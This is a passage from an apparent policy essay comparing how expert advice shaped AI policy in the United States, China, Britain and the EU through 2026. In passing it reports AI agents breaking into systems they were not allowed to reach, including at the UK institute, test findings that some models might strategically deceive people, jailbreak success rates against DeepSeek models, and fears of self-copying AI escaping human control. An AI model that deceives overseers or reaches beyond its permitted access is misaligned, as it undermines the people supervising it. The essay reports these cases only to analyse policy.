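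On 14 September, two days after Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). Yet in the same message he boasted that his administration had already restricted a developer, stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

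On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. These steps also fit the second level. The accord could matter more if auditors found a serious problem and a company delayed a model because of it, but it does not require a company to do so.

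The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Shortly afterwards Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", and said he was willing to work with Democrats on them. His position had changed less than it seemed, although the timing suggests that the election influenced him. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had already reported on 13 September, the day before Trump wrote of a conspiracy, that he was not against some guardrails. In November he may have been restating the same view in a friendlier way for a Congress he would soon have to deal with.

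His administration was more consistent about China. The Commerce Department's chip controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but let them rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit.

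The rule can cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Suppliers also need licences to ship the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of smuggling.

A scandal probably influenced the timing of the export rule more than expert advice did. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly accused Lutnick's Commerce Department of acting too late. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed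 the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The department also formally cancelled the worldwide chip rule that Biden's officials had issued in January 2025 and Trump's had never enforced. But some lawyers found the replacement similar enough to call it *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), after the old rule's name. The two administrations disagreed sharply about rules for American developers, but both ended up licensing chips worldwide to keep China behind. Like the earlier chip controls, the new rule gets no credit on the five-level test.

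### More fear, but of what?

American officials feared AI more in late 2026 than at the start of 2025. Fear of AI can have opposite effects on a state's interests, depending on what its officials fear.

In the spring, administration officials were mostly afraid of others having models like Mythos. Sacks said the real issue was that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. According to TechCentral.ie, a senior White House official told reporters that the administration's "AI hawks", including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wanted to do everything possible to stop the technology "ending up in China". That fear gives a government more reason to want the best model first, both to repair its own systems and to threaten its rival's.

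The illustrative game shows how large this effect can be. The chance of catastrophe was 10 per cent with one state racing and 12 per cent with both, and being left behind was worth 0. Under those assumptions, a state did best to hold back if it was at least 49 per cent sure that its rival would too. Suppose officials then learn that a rival with a much better hacking model could cripple their banks and hospitals, and they lower the value of being left behind to −3. Holding back while the rival races now yields 0.90 × (−3) − 0.10 × 20 = −4.70 instead of −2.00. Having learned of a real danger from AI, the officials would be much less willing to slow down, because they would need to be about 86 per cent sure that their rival would hold back too.

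The July attack could have produced the other kind of fear, that nobody, including their owners, can fully control the most capable systems. That fear makes winning less valuable, and it was closer to what Amodei and others were warning about in September. Some officials may have come to share it, but it had not changed the government's policy by the end of November. No American rule required all developers to test their models, let alone delay one, and the voluntary promises had not reduced the country's capabilities.

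CBS asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the risks were manageable, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He could accept safeguards as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions.

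## How China's policy changed, 2017 to 2026

Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed official clearance to offer a chatbot to the public, so Trump was wrong to say that China had no restrictions. No American law requires such clearance of all developers. But the clearance process mainly covers what chatbots tell people, and the Chinese government has not withdrawn its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI.

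### The 2017 plan and AlphaGo

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it set three target dates:

- by 2020, Chinese AI would keep pace with the best in the world, and the core industry would be worth more than 150 billion yuan;
- by 2025, some Chinese technologies would lead the world, and the core industry would be worth more than 400 billion yuan;
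- by 2030, China would be the world's "primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in 2017, called AI a new focus of international competition and sought a first-mover advantage for China. It expected AI to help with economic growth, health care, policing and national defence, and admitted that China lagged in basic theory and high-end chips. It also promised that AI would be kept "safe, reliable, and controllable", and that China would be able to assess its security by 2025. Later Chinese statements about controllable AI therefore show a change only if they go further than the 2017 plan.

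*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology drove the plan. The ministry was losing influence, and the plan gave it a new office to promote AI, so it had its own reasons to tell leaders that AI was important. Creemers thought the plan was more like a wish list than a moon landing, and that some phrases were included only to placate other parts of the bureaucracy.

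Scientists supplied much of the plan's content. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, had run a project on "AI 2.0", an idea that Pan had set out in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, a book from the project lists five technologies driving AI 2.0, including "cross-media intelligence" and swarms of cooperating machines or people. The State Council's targets for 2020 list essentially the same five. This close match is good evidence that the academy's experts influenced the plan. Pan later directed the national committee that advises on AI strategy, according to GMT8 Press' *Special large models are becoming increasingly important* (2025).

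Companies may also have influenced the plan. In 2015, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a large state investment in AI and welcomed military funding for it. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) notes that the plan resembled his proposal and that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may have helped formulate it. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

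Many accounts credit China's 2017 AI plan to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about ten years earlier than experts had expected, and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The most direct evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government. They told The New York Times that the defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. An article carried by CNAS (2017) makes the stronger claim that the matches galvanised politicians.

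But the government was already interested in AI before AlphaGo's matches. The State Council had included AI in its "Internet Plus" campaign in 2015. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, and CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that officials wrote it to carry out that campaign. The matches probably made AI a higher priority for China's leaders and made them more willing to listen to people who already had proposals, much as Mythos did in Washington ten years later.

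Two strategy papers that the Obama White House published in October 2016 may also have helped prompt China's plan. The Chinese drafters wrote that the major developed countries were issuing AI plans to strengthen their competitiveness and security, though they named no country in that passage. A ministry that wanted money would have cited foreign plans whether or not it was worried about them. The passage is therefore better evidence that rivalry was a persuasive argument in Beijing than that rivalry caused the plan.

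Overall, the 2017 plan supports the view that expert advice makes states want more AI. Advisers said AI could make China richer and stronger, a foreign success made the claim believable, and the government adopted the advisers' programme.

### How advice reaches Chinese leaders

The Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, regularly invites academics to lecture it. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke about AI in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did so in April 2025. In a 2018 lecture to the national legislature's standing committee, Tan Tieniu called AI a "double-edged sword", according to DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

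Other experts advise through committees and institutes. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. He is also the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute that the Foreign Ministry relies on heavily because the ministry has little technical knowledge of its own. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes these arrangements and finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, meaning that the powerful agencies cannot test advanced models and the people who can have little power.

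Warnings about political content probably reach China's leaders faster than warnings about losing control of AI, because the scientists who worry about control have no channel comparable to that of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC regulates the internet and approves chatbots for release, and its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. It sits under a Party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so the Asia Society expects its assessments of AI threats to reach the leadership quickly.

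Several of those scientists do hold prominent posts:

- Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua, have signed joint statements with Western scientists on limits that AI should not cross.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in February 2025.
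- Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models in July 2025.

Yao and Xue also backed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that appeared in February 2025. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. None of these scientists has authority to negotiate for the government.

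Some of their advice encourages the use of AI. In August 2025 Zhang Yaqin and Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the state planning commission, promoted "AI Plus" in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily (Zhang and Huo, 2025). AI Plus is the government's programme for using AI throughout the economy. Zhang could sincerely want both faster adoption and firm limits, but the government can follow only the parts of his advice that it likes, as the US government can with Amodei's.

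Experts in state media were also enthusiastic in March 2026, when the legislature approved the next five-year plan. In China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026), the engineer Chen Xiaohong expected the programme to be a key driver of new industries. In China Daily's *NPC deputy Pan Jiaofeng* (2026), the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences think tank said that China led the world in some areas of AI. State newspapers choose whom to print, so these articles show which advice the government wanted people to hear rather than what most Chinese scientists think.

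### Official statements about risk

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of policy for years. Its decision called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). This call appears in a passage about public safety, alongside disasters and food and drug safety. The decision also promised better management of generative AI, but in a separate passage about governing the internet. The drafters therefore seem to have regarded AI safety as more than a matter of censorship.

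Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought risks and challenges the country had never faced. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He spent more of the session on development than on risk, and discussed advanced chips and self-reliance. In July 2025 China published a 13-point global action plan for AI governance. One point was on safety, and most of the others covered topics such as infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries.

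China's most specific document about catastrophic AI risks came from technical bodies. In September 2025 a national standards committee and a computer emergency centre, working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), it covers the use of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the risk that AI copies itself until humans lose control of it. This goes well beyond the 2017 plan's general promise of controllable AI. But the framework is guidance, and according to the article, talk about risk in China is still more common than concrete action.

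The Party's October 2025 proposals for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) called for full adoption of AI Plus. They also listed AI, along with biology, nuclear technology and space, among new fields in which the country should strengthen its security.

Xi himself gave the most prominent warning, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He asked how people could get along with "thinking machines" and said that AI must be "secure and controllable" (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). He compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), and called for laws, risk assessments and emergency systems to keep it under human control. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security asked for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks.

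Xi has led China throughout this period, so a change of leader cannot explain the new language, though it can explain much of the American record. Possible causes include the release of ChatGPT, which had alarmed governments around the world, and expert advice. Chinese scientists signed their joint statement on red lines a few months before the Third Plenum, which fits the view that the leadership learned from experts, but no public record connects the statement to the plenum.

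### Money, chips and the armed forces

None of this slowed the effort to build AI. The state chip fund raised another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. China's AI industries were worth more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025, and The Nation Thailand reports that officials expected them to grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026. If the 1 trillion yuan figure covers the same companies as the 2017 plan's "core industry", China reached its 2030 target five years early.

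Military interest has continued too. The 2017 plan called for AI to support commanders' decisions and defence equipment, and for the military and civilians to share their advances. In 2018 the armed forces set up groups in technology centres such as Shenzhen and Xi'an to spot commercial breakthroughs and bring them to military users. The Asia Society reports that these groups seem to have kept working through recent purges of senior officers.

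On 14 September 2026 a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about Amodei's essay. Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Several outlets reported that month that China had rejected calls to slow AI down, but Guo's reply was less definite. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, but he had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting China's chips. Guo could have been objecting to either part.

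Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report that cites Bloomberg, and NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* both treat his answer as a rejection of the slowdown. The NDTV Profit report adds that the ministry wanted countries to promote AI's development in an open and inclusive way. At the least, the ministry did not endorse a slower pace when it had an easy opportunity to do so. The state-run Global Times had already dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

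### Fear of catastrophe, control of content, or diplomacy

Chinese leaders may talk about AI risk because they fear a catastrophe, because they want to control the information AI gives their citizens, or because such talk helps a country that is behind in AI. These motives can coexist, and different agencies may have different ones.

The framework of September 2025 is the strongest evidence that some officials fear catastrophe. It addresses AI that copies itself, a danger that is irrelevant to censorship and more specific than diplomacy requires. State-backed scientists are also looking for such dangers. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 large models, found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and saw signs that several might deceive people strategically.

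Leaders have not acted as if they fully share this fear. In the framework, the technical bodies warn that open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, make misuse easier to spread. Ten months later, Xi called for more open source. He may think the benefits outweigh the danger, and he has a good commercial reason to think so, since Chinese companies have won users abroad through open models.

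Content control explains the binding rules better. According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Chinese regulators and companies have concentrated on keeping models in line with the Party's priorities. In US government tests, standard tricks for getting round a model's safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American ones. A government mainly worried about terrorists using chatbots would probably have demanded stronger safeguards. However, a rival government ran the tests, and the DeepSeek model the article names predates the 2025 framework.

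According to the article, the focus on content is also widening. The CAC has proposed rules for AI that imitates people, out of concern that users could become addicted to it or dependent on it. This is a concern about harm, but a very different one from concern about extinction.

Concern for political control and fear of catastrophe may also be harder to separate in China than elsewhere. A party that tries to control every powerful institution would dislike AI that nobody controls, even if no scientist had warned it. Vesti.bg reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure together when he described the risks of misused AI. Chinese leaders might therefore be receptive to scientists' warnings about control, for reasons largely unrelated to the scientists' own.

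In September 2026, China's spokesman attacked Amodei's essay asking American laboratories, which were ahead, to slow down. He apparently objected because the essay combined the slowdown with chip controls. His response does not fit the simplest diplomatic explanation, that China wants the leader to slow down, because in that case China should have welcomed the essay.

In its diplomacy, China seems to want access to AI technology more than restraint in developing it. In Shanghai, Xi opposed technological barriers and the overuse of national security to justify them, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China also wants to host a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The Foreign Ministry had said in June that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).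 These positions could win China friends and technology without slowing AI development in any country, including China.

If the talk of risk were only for foreigners, it would be missing from documents written for Chinese readers. Siddiqui and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, excluding international declarations. The two countries' documents agreed at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy, so diplomacy cannot be the whole explanation. But many of the shared concerns, such as unreliable systems and a lack of transparency, are ordinary product faults, and the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before most of the statements described above.

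### What outsiders cannot see

Future decisions could show which motive matters most. Fear of catastrophe would be the best explanation if regulators held back a commercially valuable model because it could help someone make a pathogen, if they restricted the open release of the most capable models, or if safety rules covered the systems that companies and the armed forces keep to themselves. Content control would be the better explanation if new rules still dealt mainly with what the public reads. If China took the lead in AI and its leaders then stopped talking about human control, their earlier statements about it would probably have been diplomacy.

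The best evidence about past decisions would be the lectures and briefings that leaders received, but the government publishes only short summaries of the Politburo's sessions, not the lectures. The best testimony about why the 2017 plan was so ambitious still comes from two anonymous professors, whereas reporters in Washington learned within days who had telephoned Trump about his AI order.

Foreign researchers also have trouble finding people in China who will talk to them. *Negotiating the future of AI* (Richter, 2026) reports 40 interviews with AI experts in Germany, the United States and China. The ten Chinese experts all worked in industry or universities. Chinese journalists were willing to be consulted but declined interviews, and few campaign groups in China work on AI. Outsiders would probably not know if Chinese officials were arguing about whether the AI race is worth running.

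On the five-level test, China's statements clearly reach the first level. Its new institutes and the safety association reach the second, although China has no single state body that tests frontier models as CAISI does in the United States. The CAC's clearance rules bind Chinese developers, so on paper China reaches the third level, one above the United States. However, the 2023 rules exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public, so a laboratory can train the most capable model it can afford. The government also wrote the rules mainly to control content, which fits Kalish's finding that ideology and national security came first in Beijing. The rules are therefore weak evidence that China wants advanced AI less than it did, and the second level is a fairer score. Nothing on the public record reaches the fourth level, because the largest constraint on Chinese AI has been a chip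 shortage that Washington imposed.

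## Britain and the European Union, outside the two-power race

Britain and the European Union are unlikely to build the most capable AI first, but they heard the same warnings as the United States and China. If the race for first place stops governments from following expert advice, Britain and the European Union should have followed it more closely than the two leaders. If they haven't, either something else is holding governments back or the advice is less persuasive than its supporters think.

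Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list the EU, France and Britain, as well as the two leading powers, among those that have declared an aim to lead in AI. They also cite a count from early 2020 of at least 50 countries that had a national AI strategy or were writing one. Most of those countries had no prospect of coming first, so governments can value AI highly without being in the race.

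### Britain's turn to safety in 2023

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and no new law for the time being. In April it gave £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on. The taskforce's main purpose was to give Britain its own capabilities and spread the use of safe models.

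On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government mentioned "existential threats" in its account. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had called in an April essay for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Hogarth's taskforce hired researchers to study the dangers of frontier models.

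Within a few months, under the same prime minister, the government had turned a body meant to build national capability into one that mostly examined risk. This is the best British evidence for Haas's view. Sunak also had a political motive, because safety was an area of AI where Britain could plausibly lead. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government described the country as a world leader in "responsible, safe AI innovation".

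The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Officials wrote *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* for it, and acknowledged there that some experts considered some of the risks overstated. They described the overarching risk as a loss of trust that would "permanently deny us and future generations its transformative positive benefits". A government that reasons this way can accept every warning in the paper and still want AI as much as before.

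Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that the state needed its own experts because only governments had the secret knowledge required to test for some national security threats. Several of those experts came from the companies they would be testing. Geoffrey Irving had worked at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had led a governance team at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the AI Security Institute. Sunak still said he would not "rush to regulate", and companies shared their models with the institute voluntarily.

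### Growth, security and a missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). If it had kept that promise, Britain would have reached the third level of the five-level test.

In January 2025 the government instead launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle presented to the Commons as part of its programme for economic growth (*Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*). The plan's 50 recommendations included more computing power, investment in British AI companies and wider access to public data, according to CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, had called for governments to build up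 their own capacity to deal with AI's risks when he was Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit. The government gave priority to his advice on growth, which supports the view that expert advice often makes states want AI more.

The following month Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vance had dismissed safety worries. On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It gave the institute a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the changes as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

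The new name changed the institute's emphasis more than its subject. Kyle's letter to Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, still cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from criminals who misuse them. But ministers also said, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, that the democratic world had to "maintain our leadership in AI". A British government that thinks this way may count an American lead as partly its own and be reluctant to see it shrink. Britain is therefore a less neutral test case than its small AI industry suggests.

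Britain's planned AI bill never came. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. By December, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill".

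That summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into systems they were not supposed to reach, did not change this. One of the incidents happened at the institute itself. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament on 7 September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that such agents could pose a significant risk to public safety if their capabilities outran the means of controlling them. He announced £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents, but no frontier AI bill. He also wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI.

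A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support a bill to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

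### A warning from inside government

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, because AI companies might soon build new models with little or no human involvement. He was relying on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

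Few public records connect expert advice to a leader's words so directly, but the letter was not the only influence on Burnham. The previous week, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools had forced some services at the work and pensions ministry offline. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. Narayan had said in October that Burnham would make AI a central focus of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The letter cannot have caused that decision, though earlier briefings from the institute might have.

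Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans always keep control of AI, developers report incidents quickly and independent experts check their work (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Enforcing the rule on human control could stop companies from letting AI build its successors, which would mean giving up real capability. The compact is so far only a proposal to other countries. At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a bill on cyber security, but did not announce any requirement for developers to have their models tested.

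### How experts shaped the EU's AI Act

In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes European Union laws, appointed 52 people from universities, companies and campaign groups to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published ethics guidelines in 2019 with seven requirements for "trustworthy" AI, including human oversight. It also recommended stricter rules for riskier uses, and the Commission based its 2021 proposal for an AI Act on that principle.

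The group was hardly an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because its members did not share values or a policy aim. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that industry had weakened a list of uses that Europe should never allow. The group also advised on investment and asked the EU to spend more on AI. Its advice therefore supported restricting some uses of AI while leading officials to value the technology more.

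The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use, such as sorting job applications, and had almost nothing on models that can do many things. Researchers and campaigners objected that the makers of these models would escape responsibility for dangers that the companies using them could not fix. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied on this point since 2021, and member governments had begun adding general-purpose systems to their draft before ChatGPT appeared. The shock of ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why they started, though it probably explains why the European Parliament wanted much stronger rules in 2023.

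In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies trying to compete with the American laboratories. Governments with a company to protect were the least willing to accept the rules, although no European state was in a military race for the lead in AI.

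Negotiators reached a compromise that December. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Lawmakers included two of safety researchers' concerns, loss of control and models that copy themselves, in the Act's list of dangers to consider. The developers' duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of a code that explains how to meet them.

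### Competitiveness and delay

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He blamed heavy regulation and weak investment in new technology, among other causes. The Commission acted quickly on this expert advice. At the Paris summit in February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. An "AI Continent" action plan followed in April.

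In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay part of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the delay took effect on 27 July, days before the duties were due to start. Companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring or medical devices. The same law banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

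The delay left the duties for general-purpose models in place. This could mean that European officials took the dangers of the most capable models more seriously than those of ordinary products. But Europe also gave up less by keeping the duties for the most capable models, because they fall mainly on a few American businesses, while the high-risk duties would have fallen on thousands of European ones.

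### How governments describe AI

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Schmid, Pham and Ferl, 2024) compared American, Chinese and EU policy documents. It found that all three governments treated AI as a tool for solving national problems, presented its risks as manageable and regarded it as a military capability. They also emphasised reliable, explainable systems under human control, partly to encourage people to trust and adopt them.

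If governments valued AI highly only because of the race for first place, the EU's documents should have looked different. But the paper was a close reading meant to bring out similarities that earlier scholars had neglected, and it cannot show how strongly each government held its views. Schmid and her co-authors also point out that the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act is therefore good evidence of how Europeans want to regulate AI as a product, but not of what they think AI adds to their security.

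### What holds back states outside the race

The EU has gone further than either leading power in binding the developers of the most capable models, as we would expect if rivalry keeps states from revising their strategic interests. It belongs at the third level of the five-level test, though most of the developers it binds are foreign. Britain belongs at the second level. It has one of the world's strongest testing bodies but no binding rules for frontier developers, so staying out of the race was not enough to produce such rules.

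Economic competition explains much of the difference between what experts asked for and what these governments did. Losing sales of AI models doesn't threaten a country's survival, so the realist argument that a state can't risk its survival doesn't apply here, though realists could reply that economic competition is rivalry too. The ozone agreement shows that governments sometimes accept commercial losses on expert advice.

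Dependence on the United States also matters, particularly for Britain. Its institute can test American models only if the companies and Washington allow it. The Trump administration temporarily blocked access for testers outside the United States in 2026, but by 12 October the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A government that wants to keep this access has a reason to avoid rules that American companies dislike. The EU also depends on American technology, but a company that refused to follow its rules would risk losing a market of about 450 million people.

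Dependence can also make a state want more AI of its own. In June 2026, days after American export controls had led Anthropic to take down two models, a minister told the Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign" AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An ally's export controls seem to have strengthened the argument for national capability, much as a rival's actions would.

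The comparison is also weak because Britain may have little reason to hold back alone. In the illustrative game, a state had reason to do so only if its own racing would add substantially to the danger. Britain controls few projects that could add that much, and stopping them would barely reduce the risk from American and Chinese ones. A British government that fully believed the warnings might therefore do little at home and put its effort into an international agreement. Burnham's conduct is consistent with that, but also with wanting credit for leadership without the drawbacks of regulation.

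The institute's survival is clearer evidence for Haas. It has lasted through three prime ministers and two governing parties, and it kept warning about control after ministers renamed it. De Zoete, one of the directors who wrote to Burnham, had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. The institute's American counterpart also survived a change of government, but with about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In Europe, the High-Level Expert Group disbanded in 2020, but lawmakers cited its seven principles in the AI Act and created a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to dangerous models. That panel has a legal basis, whereas Britain's institute still relies on voluntary agreements.

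Some of the people who built the British system have since moved to the industry. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs found no reason to see the post as a reward, but noted that he had introduced policies that might have benefited such a company (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). In a letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee raised concerns about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role. The institute gives ministers advice that doesn't depend on such people, though it still needs the companies' permission to examine their models.

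## Can experts move both rivals at once?

An agreement to slow the race would need both the United States and China, and neither is likely to hold back alone. Even a government that fears AI may keep racing if it doubts that its rival will stop, as in the illustrative game. Experts therefore have to persuade both governments and show each that the other is persuaded. The second task is harder, because a government that only wants its rival to slow down will say the same things as one that is really afraid.

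An international network of scientists could help by presenting the same evidence in Washington and Beijing, so neither government could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda. Its members could also tell their own officials what their foreign colleagues believe, as American and Soviet scientists did in the Cold War. But scientists can vouch only for each other. If Chinese researchers say they fear losing control of AI, an American official learns little about China's plans unless he also knows that Xi Jinping listens to them.

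### The scientists' networks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, who issue joint statements. Asia Society lists statements from Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. In Beijing the researchers proposed "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They signed as individuals, so the statements do not bind any government.

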